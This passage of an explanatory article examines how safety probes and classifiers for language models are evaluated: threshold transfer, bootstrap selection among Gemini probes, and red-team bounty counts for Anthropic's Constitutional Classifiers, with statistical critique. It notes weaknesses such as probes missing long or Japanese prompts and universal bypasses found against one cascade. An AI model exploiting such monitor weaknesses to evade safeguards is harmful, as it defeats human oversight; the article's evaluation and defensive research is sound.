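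When the data changes, the threshold can fail as well as the ranking. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. For the Gemini probes, none of the ordinary requests in the validation data involved coding, while all of those in the test data did.

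### Choosing among near-ties

To compare two designs, Kramár and colleagues used a bootstrap that imitates their own selection procedure:

1. From the 100 trained probes of one design, draw 100 at random, allowing repeats.
2. Keep the one with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
3. Do the same for the other design.
4. Repeat many times and count how often each design has the lower test loss.

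The selected design beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of bootstrap rounds and the mean linear probe in all of them. It won 51% of rounds against AlphaEvolve's design and 48% against a version of the selected probe that combined scores differently, so the bootstrap gave no reason to prefer any of these three leading designs.

These percentages describe what might happen if the team trained the probes again with new seeds. They are not the probability that a design is better on new traffic, because every round reuses the same validation and test items. They also don't represent 100 fresh seeds very well. The probe with the lowest validation loss appears in 63% of the rounds and is selected whenever it appears. The second best is selected in another 23% and the third in about 9%, so each design's result depends almost entirely on three of its 100 probes. The team smoothed the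 distribution for the error bars in its charts to reduce this problem.

The error bars for probes also leave out the noise from having a limited number of test items, while those for language models include only that noise. Applying the paper's language-model formula to the selected probe gives its 2.64% test loss a standard error of about 0.2 points, assuming independent items. Most of this error comes from ten false alarms among 812 long benign inputs. The probe's 0.9-point lead over the plain attention probe is too large for that much noise to explain. But the other version of the selected design had a test loss of 2.50%, and a gap of 0.14 points is too small to distinguish from noise.

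The researchers preferred the selected probe to that version, even though the selected probe had slightly higher test loss, because that version had much wider error bars. In effect, they treated the losses as tied and chose the probe that was more stable across seeds. This makes sense if a company expects to train a new probe for every new version of Gemini. Stability across seeds matters much less for a single finished probe.

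The choice also used test results, so the test set was no longer entirely fresh. The resulting optimistic bias is probably small, because there were so few finalists and the one chosen did not have the lowest score. *The Entanglement Wall* warns that its own estimates may be optimistic for a similar reason, since the researchers chose some candidates after seeing results on the target data.

### Old attacks and new attackers

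In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their detectors with a fixed set of old attacks and with live attacks on finished systems. The detectors look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fixed set had about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work the team had never used for training. The researchers set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

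The best probe read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and let about 1.4% of attacks through. Probes that read fewer layers always did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a second classifier about a third as large.

An all-layer probe is linear, but on Llama-3.3-70B it would have about 655,000 weights, compared with 8,192 for a single-layer probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained their all-layer probe on roughly a quarter of their data and found that more examples didn't improve it, so they had enough data. With that much data, the extra layers helped, even against unfamiliar attackers, and a rule that favoured fewer weights would have led to a worse probe.

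The 1.4% is probably a little too low, because the team used the same evaluation data to compare training losses, smoothing windows and numbers of layers. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did. Setting thresholds on WildChat hid this weakness, because its everyday conversations presumably include few such requests.

The researchers then combined pairs of detectors by a weighted average of their scores:

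$$z=\alpha z_1+(1-\alpha)z_2$$

The researchers chose *α* for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set, so the reported results for pairs are optimistic. The effect is likely to be small for the best pair, which combines the probe with the Haiku classifier, because it has only one setting to tune and equal weights did almost as well. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were also less correlated than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers, which gives a reason for the gain other than luck.

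### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

For the live tests, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards for a method that made a protected model answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. They tested four systems. The first checks requests and answers separately. The second, an exchange classifier, judges each answer together with its request. The last two use a low-compute first stage to decide which exchanges need a stronger classifier.

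| System | Protected model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it rests on two vulnerabilities. A simple test shows how easily this could be luck. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries to the first two systems, or 24.5%. If both systems were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability of two or fewer is

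$$\sum_{x=0}^{2}\binom{15}{x}(0.245)^x(0.755)^{15-x}\approx0.25$$

Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier could be twenty times as robust as the other system or only half as robust. Reliably detecting a halving of the rate would take about 54 vulnerabilities in total, or roughly 1.9 million queries to each system.

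The uncertainty is greater still because queries from the same red-teamer are related, and a few skilled people may find most of the vulnerabilities.

The two systems also protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The total number of queries also depends on the system being tested. To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier pushes more users over that threshold, which raises the number of queries counted and lowers the vulnerability rate.

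The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, against 0.073% for the separate classifiers, so it didn't achieve its lower vulnerability rate simply by refusing more. Pooling the three newer systems, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives somewhat stronger evidence, with a probability of about 0.045 on the same test. But this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and the team had changed the rules for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving red-teamers test questions with their marking criteria, and changing the rewards.

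The time needed to find a vulnerability is even harder to compare. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours, which the paper reports as the longest minimum time of any system. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if both systems are equally hard to attack. For this reason, the researchers treat the rate per query as the main measure. A low count in a reward programme also doesn't rule out serious weaknesses. Experts working outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal methods of defeating the two-stage cascade.

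Anthropic's case for the final system depends partly on compute. The system needs about an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade, so it would be the better choice if the two were equally robust. The data can't establish equal robustness either. Red-teaming found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the final system and five in 569,000 to the cascade, so the upper 95% limit on the ratio of the final system's rate to the cascade's is about four. A developer who would accept at most a doubling of the rate would need much more red-teaming to justify the switch from vulnerability counts alone.

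### When simpler probes did better

The mean probe did best with little training data in one study and missed nearly every long attack in another. These results don't conflict. The probe's simplicity reduces overfitting when there are few examples, but the probe also treats every token as equally important. This does little harm in short prompts but much more in long ones, and training on more short examples would not have corrected it.

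Favoring simpler probes wouldn't have led to the selected Gemini probe either. That probe and the plain attention probe have about the same number of weights and differ mainly in how they combine scores across tokens, so a penalty on weights would be about the same for both. Extra complexity also doesn't reliably help, as the 20-head MultiMax probe shows.

Classifiers that tie in cross-validation can also behave very differently once the data change. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared classifiers that read a language model's attention patterns to detect harmful requests. Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a set of boosted trees all had an AUROC of about 0.98 in five-fold cross-validation. On Japanese prompts, the linear classifiers fell to between 0.01 and 0.08 and the trees to 0.23. All three did far worse than guessing because they mostly ranked benign prompts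 above harmful ones, so even the trees, which fell least, would have been useless.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) shows more clearly how much the choice of data matters. The researchers trained several probe designs on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on a 29th. The best design, an attention probe, had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, down from 0.998 on familiar data. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. The paper concludes that the held-out dataset affects scores more than the architecture does. However, a dataset that is hard for every design doesn't change their ranking. The ranking changes when a new kind of input affects designs differently, as long prompts did with the Gemini probes, and a developer can discover this only by including such inputs in the comparison.
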